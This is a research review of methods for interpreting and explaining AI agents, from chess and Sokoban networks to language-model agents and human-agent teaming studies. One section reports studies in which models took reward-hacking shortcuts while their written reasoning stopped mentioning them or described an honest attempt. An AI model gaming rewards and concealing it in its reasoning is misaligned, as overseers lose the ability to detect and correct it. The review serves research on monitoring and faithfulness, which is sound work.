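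In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) study a newer Leela network without choosing concepts in advance. For each part of the network, they train a substitute that produces nearly the same output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People then work out what each feature means from the positions that activate it most. To trace how the network arrives at a move, the researchers switch off one feature at a time and record how the move's probability and later features change.

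In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a different capture, at 35.8%. The cause seemed to be a white pawn near White's king. Removing that pawn raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%, and leaving it in place but switching off the feature that detected it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave defence too much weight. This fits the forgotten puzzles, which involved a different network and method, but it rests on a detailed study of a single position.

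The method still relies on people to interpret the features, and some features had no clear meaning. The researchers checked some of their interpretations against explicit rules. Simple interpretations, such as "opponent's knight", were right every time, but several for complex tactics were right only about 65 to 75% of the time.

Most of these studies also depend on networks that keep the layout of the board, so that researchers know which activations belong to which square. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess network deliberately designed to keep this layout, which processes each square separately and scores each move by its starting and landing squares. The design also added over 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, so designers may have good reason to use such networks even if they aren't trying to make them easier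 to interpret.

Other chess networks read a game as a list of moves, which makes it much harder to link an activation to a square. The same problem arises with language-model agents, which may receive the key-and-door grid as a written description and have no fixed set of activations for the doorway.

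## What language-model agents represent and write as they act

A language model takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. A program gives the model a description of the task and the current situation, finds an action in the model's output, carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. For the key-and-door grid, the prompt might show the grid as rows of letters, and the model would output "left".

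Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An observer can read this text before every action, which isn't possible with a chess or Sokoban network. Researchers can also compare the model's internal activity before and after it writes. But a language-model agent's goal is harder to identify, because it depends on the prompt as well as on training.

### A language model in a grid world

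The experiments in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, picked up a useless key were part of a larger study by Arghal and colleagues. The model always saw the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. When language-model agents see only part of a grid, even leading models backtrack pointlessly, and it becomes hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of interest in the goal.

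The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and their wall density ranged from 0 (no inner walls) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the agent 10 times on each, stopping a run once it had taken 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route. They used a search algorithm to find the optimal moves and compared the agent's moves with them. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

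The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. An agent that had only learned to go right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed this test.

A useless key did affect the agent, which picked it up in 17% of runs without a door. In another test, the agent had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. It collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

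Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the cause differs from that of the maze agent, which learned to hoard keys in mazes where every key was useful.

### A blurred map and a short plan

To find out what the model represents before it starts reasoning, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt. Each probe received these activations and a square's coordinates, and classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. The probes weren't given the grid itself, so information about a particular layout must have come from the activations. But the small network may have extracted that information in a way that the model itself doesn't.

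The resulting map usually marks the agent and the goal correctly, but it also marks several squares around them and is less reliable about walls. The most likely square for the agent or the goal was less than two steps from the true one on average, even in the largest grids.

A blurred map might explain some of the agent's mistakes, because a move that is wrong in the real grid can be right on the agent's map. The researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were non-optimal in the real grid were optimal on the map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

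The evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests. In a grid with few walls, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wasted move can easily fit the map by chance. The share of wasted moves that fit the map was 88.4% in grids with few walls but only 37.4% in mazes. The map also predicted the agent's moves slightly less accurately than the real grid did (82.5% compared with about 87%). Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a single square each for the agent and the goal. The map did better than the real grid when they allowed several candidate squares, but allowing more candidates also makes a match easier.

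It is also unclear whether the model uses this map. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choice changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or those just before the answer. The evidence that a plan drives behaviour is much stronger for the Sokoban agents.

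The researchers also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves. Their decoder had to predict all ten at once, so it couldn't use its guess about one move to work out the next. These are the results for the best decoder:

| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

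On sequences of up to four moves, the decoder did better after reasoning than before, but on longer sequences it did worse. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. These results suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the layout of the grid and towards the next action.

The plans contain little detail. Agents often keep going in the same direction, so a decoder can easily beat random guessing. But the agent reasons afresh before each move and may change a clear plan. A decoder that had read the original plan correctly would then be marked wrong.

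### When beliefs and actions disagree

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to determine whether an agent that walks into a wall lacks a representation of the wall or has one and walks into it anyway. They ran GPT-OSS-20B 200 times on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door, for a total of 3,194 decisions.

Probes estimated the agent's belief, meaning the probability of each possible position, of holding the key and of the door being open. Inverse reinforcement learning then estimated how much the agent values each state, based on the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is the value that the agent gives up, by these estimates, when it doesn't take the best action for its belief:

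gap = (highest expected value of any action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

Suppose the decoded belief gives a 70% chance that the key is on the agent's right and a 30% chance that it is on the left. A step towards the key leads to a state worth 1, and a step away to a state worth 0. Going right then has an expected value of 0.7 and going left 0.3, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.4. An agent that goes right has a gap of 0, even if the key turns out to be on the left. If the agent could locate the key before moving, its expected value would rise from 0.7 to 1, so this information is worth 0.3.

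The researchers compared the model's moves after reasoning with its moves when forced to answer immediately. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the decoded belief became less precise. In states the probes had not been trained on, the most likely square was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The value of knowing the true state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. So reasoning seems to bring the agent's action closer to the best one under its belief, without making its belief about the grid more precise.

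The estimated values are the weak part of this calculation. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the agent before reasoning and another after. In new states, the first set predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves and the second 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the first set is mostly wrong, sensible moves will look inconsistent with the agent's values. Some of the drop in the gap may therefore come from the second set being a better estimate.

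A simpler check was to ask the model questions about the grid. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked, although it had chosen that direction. This shows that correct information doesn't guarantee a sensible action, but three selected cases can't establish how common the problem is.

To see when the agent chooses its move, the researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and forced an answer. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35. By the last quarter, that probability had risen to 0.92. The most probable move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

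In 753 decisions, the text also contained a sentence that explicitly committed to a move. The preference had almost always settled before that sentence appeared, typically 523 tokens earlier. Someone reading the reasoning as it appears would therefore learn of the choice well after it had become predictable.

The model rarely corrected a belief about the grid when it changed its favoured move. In the decisions where the researchers also asked it about the grid, its favoured move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. Its answers often all stayed correct when it switched from a good move to a bad one.

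### Signs that a run is going wrong

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) look for the moment when an agent starts to fail. The final score shows that a run failed, but not where the failure began. In one run, an agent had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. It went to the toilet and searched the shelves, then tried to use a drawer that didn't exist.

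To score a step, the researchers let the agent finish the task many times from that point and average the results. They compare this score with the scores of known successful and failing steps. A step counts as successful if its score is typical of the successes and fewer than about 10% of the failures scored as high. The rule for failing steps is the reverse. This limits each type of labelling error to 10%, provided the new steps resemble the known ones. A step that could belong to either group gets no label.

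The researchers trained separate linear probes for each step and layer to predict these labels from the activations of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. In ScienceWorld, a set of simple simulated science experiments, the probes were right 83 to 100% of the time on familiar types of task and 50 to 100% on new ones. In ALFWorld, they were right 60 to 95% of the time. All the ALFWorld figures are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 test cases per step.

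The probes were most accurate at the second step. In ScienceWorld, the agent's first step is always to reply "OK" to its instructions, so by the second step it has done almost nothing that could go wrong. The probes may partly detect which tasks are too hard for the agent, rather than mistakes it has made during the run. They also can't reveal an unexpected goal, because the task's own score defines success. In the key-and-door grid, such a probe could estimate whether a key collector will reach the exit, but not whether reaching the exit is its goal.

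In a preliminary test, Kaur and colleagues shifted the activations towards "success" at the third step, which improved accuracy by 1.1%. Three methods that use more computation improved it by 2.8 to 6.8%. In one example, the original agent got stuck because it acted as if it were holding a thermometer it didn't have, while the adjusted agent completed the task.

### Forecasts that execution can check

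When a coding agent edits a program to fix one test, it may break another without noticing. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, train agents to predict what will happen before each tool call, such as an edit or a test run. The agent writes:

- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken
- a forecast of whether the check it is about to run will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will run without an error
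- the word "trust" if it commits to the forecast, or "abstain" if it doesn't.

The agent then acts, and a program compares the forecast with the result. A separate explainer made the forecasts for the simulated taxi, but here the agent states its own, in a form anyone can check. Many actions, such as opening a file, don't test anything, so for those the program can check only whether the command ran properly.

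The agents first learn from successful runs, to which the researchers added forecasts based on what actually happened. They then practise with reinforcement learning. If an agent trusts a forecast and the forecast is right, it earns α points. If the forecast is wrong, it loses

γ = α × q / (1 − q)

where q is a target accuracy. A forecast with a probability p of being right therefore earns pα − (1 − p)γ on average, which is positive only if p is greater than q. With a target of 75%, for example, a wrong forecast costs three times as much as a right one earns. Abstaining also costs something, so the agent can't avoid the issue by never committing itself.

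The reward applies only to the decision to trust a forecast. A separate training signal trains the agent to write forecasts that match the real result, so the agent gains nothing directly from writing an optimistic one.

During this training, the share of correct forecasts about checks rose from 44% to 69% for the largest agent, which has 32 billion parameters. Part of this increase could come from the agent getting better at programming, because when more of its tests pass, a forecast of a pass is right more often.

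The forecasts do seem to help the agent work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the results were:

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No written summary or forecast | 51.0% |
| Written memory of earlier steps | 52.4% |
| Forecasts, but no reward for trusting the right ones | 54.2% |
| Full method | 57.2% |

The agents can also use their forecasts to choose between actions. If an agent abstains or expects a failure, the program generates three alternatives and carries out the action with the best forecast. This raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's score from 46.2% to 48.6%, but the largest agent's score only from 57.2% to 57.8%.

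A forecast can be correct without explaining what the agent is trying to do. "The test will pass" is equally accurate whether the agent repairs the program or adds a special case just to pass the test. The summary might distinguish the two, but nothing checks it, so Ge and colleagues exclude it from reinforcement learning.

### How the written reasoning affects the action

Okcu and colleagues found that the reasoning a model writes affects the move it chooses. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. When forced to answer, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67. The move it had originally made in response to the prompt got only 0.13 to 0.17.

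The researchers could also change the model's decision by adding a single sentence stating that its second choice was correct. The model always switched if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and it still switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. Targeted changes to the activations had much less effect. Shifting them towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random shift did.

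*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that move files, some of which are locked. The researchers prepared two versions of each history, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked, and let the model reason about each. They then gave the model the locked version with the reasoning from the unlocked one. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

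In a further test, Qwen3-8B had to keep track of a file whose lock had changed. When the reasoning stayed the same, switching between the two histories changed, in at most two pairs, whether the model moved the file. The description of the lock in the reasoning had far more effect than the record of what had happened to the lock.

So the text can strongly influence the action, at least in these small models and simple tasks. It can still be a poor explanation, because the decision may not follow from the reasons given. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that the agents in its social simulations carry out the decisions they state but fail to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. Checking whether an agent does what it said it would do, as Procedure-Aware Evaluation does for promises to customers, would not reveal this problem. *Doing What They Say* also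 warns that findings about faithfulness can depend on how it is measured.

*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers change whatever the agent described as decisive in its reasoning. If an agent writes that it is fetching the key because the door is locked, the researchers can remove the door. This works like the earlier tests of causal explanations, except that the researchers use the agent's own text to choose what to change.

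### What the reasoning leaves out

Earlier research is mixed on how much models reveal. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which models often based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. These findings are compatible because a model can copy a hint without working anything out in writing.

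By this standard, the first half of the grid agent's reasoning looks more informative than the second. Early on, the model's eventual move is far from certain, so the text probably helps determine it. Once the model's preference has settled, the remaining text may contribute little to the choice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that other researchers call such text "performative".

Training can also make reasoning less revealing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but among the shortcuts the model took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

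*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run with the drop was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. At the end of that run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it remained useful for catching individual cases.

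Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep a model's written reasoning accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to take shortcuts during reinforcement learning. In some runs, the researchers used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. These models still took shortcuts, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This penalty isn't designed to suppress any particular topic, so developers could cause the same effect without meaning to.

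Models may also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored very highly on a test of this ability, which nobody had measured when the model came out. A high score makes an absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything.

Some newer models may do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. If agents make more of their decisions this way, observers will have to rely more on examining their internal activity and on experiments that change their situation.

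## Giving explanations while the task is under way

Most of the methods described so far let the observer replay an episode, pause it or run the agent again. Someone who supervises a robot or plays alongside an agent can't do this. They see each moment once and may have only a second or two to decide whether to step in.

It's also harder to explain an action correctly before the episode ends. Once the agent in the key-and-door grid has reached the exit, anyone can see that it used the key to open the door. But when it takes its first step to the left, an explanation has to rely on a forecast, which may be wrong, or the agent may change course.

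### What people want to know during a game

Professional commentators explain play in real time. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) examines how 16 of them, working in pairs, covered games from ten StarCraft II matches. The players were human, but the researchers wanted to learn how a system might explain an AI agent.

The commentators almost always kept a list of actions in progress on the screen, such as buildings under construction. In the ten games, they opened the list of each player's current units 51 times, often because a fight was about to start. They switched to a single player's view 36 times, mostly to judge what that player had learned by scouting. They opened extra displays of performance, such as units lost, only 18 times. Basic figures such as resources were always visible, so they didn't ignore performance altogether. They looked at measures of past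 performance 13 times, 10 of them shortly after a fight, when there was time to look back.

In a companion study, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, had 20 StarCraft players watch a 16-minute recording in pairs. The researchers told them that one player was an AI, although both were human professionals. The viewers could pause and rewind, and they asked each other 202 questions. The researchers sorted these questions, and the 1,024 explanations from the commentators, into the same categories:

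| Question | Commentators' explanations | Viewers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or what did the player do? | 595 (58%) | 148 (73%) |
| What could happen? | 376 (37%) | 16 (8%) |
| How should one play? | 233 (23%) | 9 (4%) |
| How good was that action? | 112 (11%) | 8 (4%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 (3%) | 14 (7%) |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 (1%) | 7 (3%) |

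The commentators' percentages add up to more than 100 because one explanation could answer several questions. Two of the ten pairs of viewers asked 140 of the questions, so the viewers' figures mainly reflect those four people.

People asked few "why" questions, but they also asked about goals in other ways. The first category is very broad and includes, for example, "is he expanding?", which is about the player's intention.

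Dodge and colleagues suggest two reasons the commentators so rarely explained why a player did something. Their audience may have known the game well enough not to need the explanation. Answering "why" also takes time, because the commentator has to connect an earlier event to a later one while new events keep happening. The commentators often gave a rule of thumb instead. One pair said that with four enemy units across the map, a player needs more fighters and so can build fewer workers. This rule suggests why the player wasn't building workers, but it may not have been that player's reason. The causal explanations of StarCraft II described earlier answered "why" questions about recorded clips, so nobody had to keep up with a live game.

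About half of the viewers' "why" questions came after something unexpected happened or something they expected didn't happen. Pairs who thought the play was standard asked no "why" questions.

Viewers also missed events they cared about. Most pairs treated building a new base as a key decision, but only one pair noted all eight new bases. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the misses to distractions, eight of which involved units that were fighting or might soon fight. Viewers stopped noting scouting once the fighting began, although the scouting continued throughout the game. A step that explains a later success, such as fetching a key, may be undramatic, so a live explanation may first have to draw attention to it.

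### Leaving out what the person already knows

Saying less is one way to save time. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to watch four simulated drones for problems such as a low battery. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and followed a briefing that covered either most or only a few of the problems to come.

A voice assistant then gave alerts. For one group, it described problems in full, in the order they arose, until its speaking time ran out. For the other, it took the briefing into account. If a person already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant might just say "battery low" and use the time saved to describe a problem the person didn't expect.

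People with the second assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the others. The gain came mainly from scenes with little briefing, where they caught 86.0% and the others caught 74.5%. The shorter alerts rarely confused people. The first click after an alert was correct 92.7% of the time, although the words alone would have led people to the right place only 29% of the time.

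However, the participants didn't remember the scene any more accurately afterwards. One wrote that each alert "was forgotten as the next came up". Helping someone act in time therefore doesn't necessarily help them understand what happened.

The study tested alerts about problems, not explanations of an agent's goals. The second assistant also differed in which problems it raised and when, so the shorter wording may not have caused the whole gain. It also had exact information about what each briefing had covered, whereas most systems would have to estimate what a person knows.

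### Announcing the agent's current subtask

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested live explanations in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by serving soup. The agent's "manager" network picks one of 12 subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and its "worker" policy chooses the moves to carry it out. Because the subtask directly influences these moves, the agent can announce it as an explanation without a separate explainer.

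The manager chooses again at every time step and often changes its choice. In a pilot with eight students, announcing every choice overwhelmed them. The final system therefore made an announcement only in four situations:

- The person was in the agent's way.
- The agent had chosen a subtask that was essential for progress, such as adding the last onion.
- The agent had travelled a certain distance since its last announcement.
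- The agent had switched to a new subtask.

It also waited at least six seconds between announcements. The study assigned 38 people to play with no announcements (14 people), written ones (14) or spoken ones (10). Each person played four rounds of 80 seconds.

| | None | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

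Announcements didn't significantly affect scores or how fast people improved. People who received them seemed to improve faster, but their average scores were lower, so they may simply have started further behind. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

Most participants were also experienced gamers. Fernandes and Sardinha cite a Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues in which simple status updates helped novices, while explanations made experts perform worse.

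The only clear result was that people who heard spoken announcements felt less of a bond with the agent than people in the other two groups. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech makes an announcement sound like a commitment, which this agent can't keep because it may choose a different subtask a moment later. One participant who got written announcements also complained that the agent would announce one thing and then do another. Others in that group overlooked the announcements for most of the game, which may be why the text did less harm. The quality of the computer voice, which varied between browsers, could also have affected the result.

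These announcements correctly reported the subtask guiding the agent at that moment, but they misled people about what it would do over the next few seconds.

Participants also complained that the agent didn't take their situation into account. One wanted it to notice a person's mistake and say "Get out the way" instead of "I'm trying to serve a plate". Another said real coordination was impossible because the agent could only guess what they wanted, and they couldn't tell it to act differently. Better wording wouldn't solve this, because the agent receives the person's position as part of the kitchen layout but has no explicit model of what the person is trying to do.

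### Showing people which goal the agent has inferred

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, studied an agent that infers its teammate's goal. In their game, a person walks to one of four stations, and the agent has to work out which one and bring the right tool. The goal is for the two to take as few steps in total as possible.

The agent starts with a probability for each of four stations. Whenever the person steps away from a station, the agent multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all four to add up to 1. If all four start at 25% and the person steps away from two of them, those two fall to about 2% each and the other two rise to about 48%. The agent treats a station as the goal once its probability passes 95%. Until then, the agent moves in a direction that suits all the most likely stations, or waits.

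The final analysis included 279 people in three groups. One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and the third never saw it. The groups didn't differ significantly in the number of steps they took (p = 0.97), the time they took (p = 0.93), or their ratings of satisfaction and mental workload.

Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude from people's written answers that sharing the inferred goals improved how they perceived the collaboration. Of the people who never saw the goals, 36% expressed confusion about the agent's behaviour, while 49% of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence the agent. ChatGPT identified these themes and one of the researchers checked them, so this is weaker evidence than the ratings.

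They suggest that the extra information may have briefly overloaded people at critical moments, although the workload ratings show no sign of it. The display may also have added little, because participants already knew their own goal and 65% of them worked out that the agent was following their direction of movement.

In the Overcooked study, the agent inferred the person's goal in all three groups, and only the display differed. The study therefore tested only whether showing people the inference helps. Participants may still have been right to want an agent that understands their situation, because the study didn't test whether the inference itself is useful.

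### Preparing people before the task starts

If there is too little time to explain an agent's behaviour during the task, one can explain it beforehand. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider a person who may take over from an agent for a fixed number of steps but incurs a penalty for doing so. A driver might do this with a self-driving car. The driver watches a short summary of the agent's behaviour in advance because, they argue, it may not be feasible to explain each state as it arises and expect the driver to decide immediately.

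The clips described earlier show moments when the agent's choice matters most by its own estimate. Menkes and colleagues instead look for a set of episodes that would teach a viewer to predict the agent. To score a candidate summary, they train a simple model on only the states and actions in it, then test the model on other episodes:

score = average of log P(agent's action | state)

The score is −0.11 if the model gives each of the agent's actions a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. There are too many possible summaries to try them all, so the method starts with random ones and repeatedly combines the best.

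The experiment used a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. Each of 160 participants watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02) and more often identified the left lane as the problem.

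The scenes were paused, so participants didn't have to decide while the car was moving. The study also had no group without a summary, so it shows that a good summary is better than a poor one but not whether a good summary is better than none.

The score also has the weakness of counting every state equally. Menkes and colleagues point out that a car that changes lanes needlessly on an empty road gives the driver no reason to take over, yet their score gives such states the same weight as any other. People in a pilot study instead paid too much attention to crashes. After seeing a summary that contained collisions, they tended to match the agent to other scenes with collisions, regardless of its speed or lane changes.

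Preparation can't cover every situation, because the agent may face one that no recorded episode contains. The person then needs an alert during the task.

### When to explain

Baier and colleagues list the timing of explanations among the open questions for agents that act over time. An explanation can come before, during or after the event it explains, and *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines this distinction formally. The summary of the car's driving comes before the event, the Overcooked announcements come during it, and most of the methods in earlier sections are for use afterwards.

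Surprise is one guide to when an explanation is needed. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described household scenes to 33 people. In one, a person asks a robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, and the odds that they wanted an explanation more than tripled with each extra point.

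They also rated how useful different explanations were. Explanations that gave the relevant circumstances, such as that the dishwasher was closed and the robot couldn't open it with its hands full, averaged 4.4 out of 5. Those that named only the overall goal averaged 1.6, probably because the person had given the robot its task and already knew the goal. With an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the goal may be what the person is unsure about.

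Wang and colleagues turned the finding about surprise into a rule. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the person would expect next. When it adopts a plan, it checks each pair of consecutive actions. If the second action isn't in the set for the first, the robot explains the second action and adds it to the set, so it won't explain the same pair again.

The rule is simple enough to run during a task, but it doesn't account for the situation. In the key-and-door grid, the agent would explain once why it was walking away from the door. If someone later unlocked the door and the agent still went for the key, it would give no explanation, although its behaviour would now be more puzzling. The researchers built the rule into a simulated robot but didn't test it with people.

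Other methods try to prevent surprise or spread explanations out. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, describes a framework that explains an action when it differs from the agent's past behaviour or seems contrary to its plan. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) presents a method that splits an explanation into parts and gives them at different points while the robot carries out its plan. People found this less demanding than hearing everything at once.

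### Explaining a change of plan

Baier and colleagues also ask how to explain a change of plan or policy. An agent can change course without changing its policy. If traffic delayed the taxi from the earlier forecasting example, it would head for the petrol station, because its policy already included that response. An explanation of the detour only has to identify the traffic as the cause. *Explainable Planning* (2017) describes the general problem as finding which observation made a planner choose as it did.

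This is easiest if the agent has explicit beliefs and plans. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes an agent that follows one plan until new information triggers another. A separate component stores the sensor readings, the beliefs they led to and the plans they triggered. If a robot in the grid was on its way to the key and learned that someone had unlocked the door, the record would show this new belief just before the robot turned round. To explain why the robot isn't doing something else, the component would run the agent's reasoning without acting on it and look for what is blocking the other plan.

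Fernandes and Sardinha note that the Overcooked agent doesn't represent why it switched subtasks or which alternatives it considered. They propose making it commit to a subtask for longer. This would make its announcements more reliable, but the agent might also react more slowly when its partner does something unexpected.

For other networks, an observer could compare forecasts from before and after the change, or decode the plan both times. The routes that researchers decoded from the Sokoban agent sometimes switched during play. Such comparisons would show that the plan had changed, but not why. To find the cause, the observer could restore parts of the earlier situation and check whether the agent returned to its first plan. This is feasible in a simulation, but rarely while the agent is at work.

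Language-model agents can write down a reason for changing plans. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives instructions for checking such reasons afterwards in the record of a run. The checker finds each change of plan, identifies the error message or observation that triggered it, and judges whether the new plan is a necessary and efficient response. This check can catch a poor reason, but a sensible reason may still not be what caused the change.

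### Events that the agent's model left out

Baier and colleagues' third question is how an agent can account for events that its model doesn't include, such as side effects of its own actions or changes in the world around it.

When something goes wrong during a task, an agent can simply report the problem. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, describes explanations that tell people a robot has unexpectedly reached a wrong state and has therefore stopped its plan. The review also warns that explanations based on a robot's internal model help only people who know that model well.

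ARTUE, a system covered in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, detects a mismatch between what it expected and what it observes, looks for an explanation, and then forms a new goal.

A reinforcement learning agent may not notice such events, because it may just choose an action for whatever state comes next. The forecasting methods could help it notice them. If an agent forecasts that the door will stay shut and then walks through it, the forecast must be wrong.

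A single failed forecast may mean little when chance is involved. A forecast with a probability of 90% should fail one time in ten even if the agent's model is perfect. Three independent forecasts like this would all fail by chance only one time in a thousand, but by the time they have failed, the person may have had to act.

A failed forecast also doesn't show what happened. The taxi's explainer, for instance, can forecast only events that someone chose in advance. If a road closed permanently, the explainer's forecasts of the drop-off would start to fail, but they wouldn't show that the road had closed.

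## Testing whether people can tell what an agent is pursuing

People can learn to predict an agent's moves and still be wrong about its goal, since the exit seeker and the key collector make the same moves in the grid with one key. Yet many studies test explanations by asking people to predict the agent's next action. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested saliency maps this way, and the StarCraft II study tested causal explanations. The test is easy to set up because researchers only have to record what the agent does. But Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the answer can be easy to guess, and that one action out of thousands reveals little about a long-term aim. Researchers also can't use the test on an explanation that mentions the next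 action, since it would contain the answer.

People can pass such a test without knowing what the agent is pursuing. For example, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers, or features, that a network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what each one means. In one state, a reader checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, which leads to action 7. Fifty participants used the tree to work out the agent's action in four cases, and they could have got all four right without knowing that the numbers came from a game.

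Matching single actions doesn't guarantee matching results either. In LunarLander, one of the trees matched the agent's action in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return. A set of equations matched the same agent's action in 73% of states and earned almost twice its return.

### Tests with a known answer

In goal identification, researchers train several agents in the same game on different rewards. They then show people an explanation of one agent and ask which reward it was trained on. The researchers know the correct answer because they chose the rewards.

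Gyevnar and Towers propose this as one of several objective measures, which record what people can do with an explanation instead of what they think of it. They illustrate the measures with a small world in which soldiers protect farmers from skeletons. For a given soldier, people might have to choose between "protect the villager", "only kill skeletons" and "die as soon as possible". These are the main measures for finding faults in an agent:

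| What people have to work out | Where the correct answer comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | the agent's behaviour | often easy to guess |
| Its overall goal | the reward it was trained on | requires several trained agents |
| Its next sub-goal | researchers' labels | no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Which change to the situation would alter its action | the agent's behaviour after the change | the smallest such change is expensive to find |

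The problem with sub-goals is smaller for agents that choose them explicitly, such as the Overcooked agent with its list of 12 subtasks. For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score and how often the partners get in each other's way. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes the more practical test described in its title.

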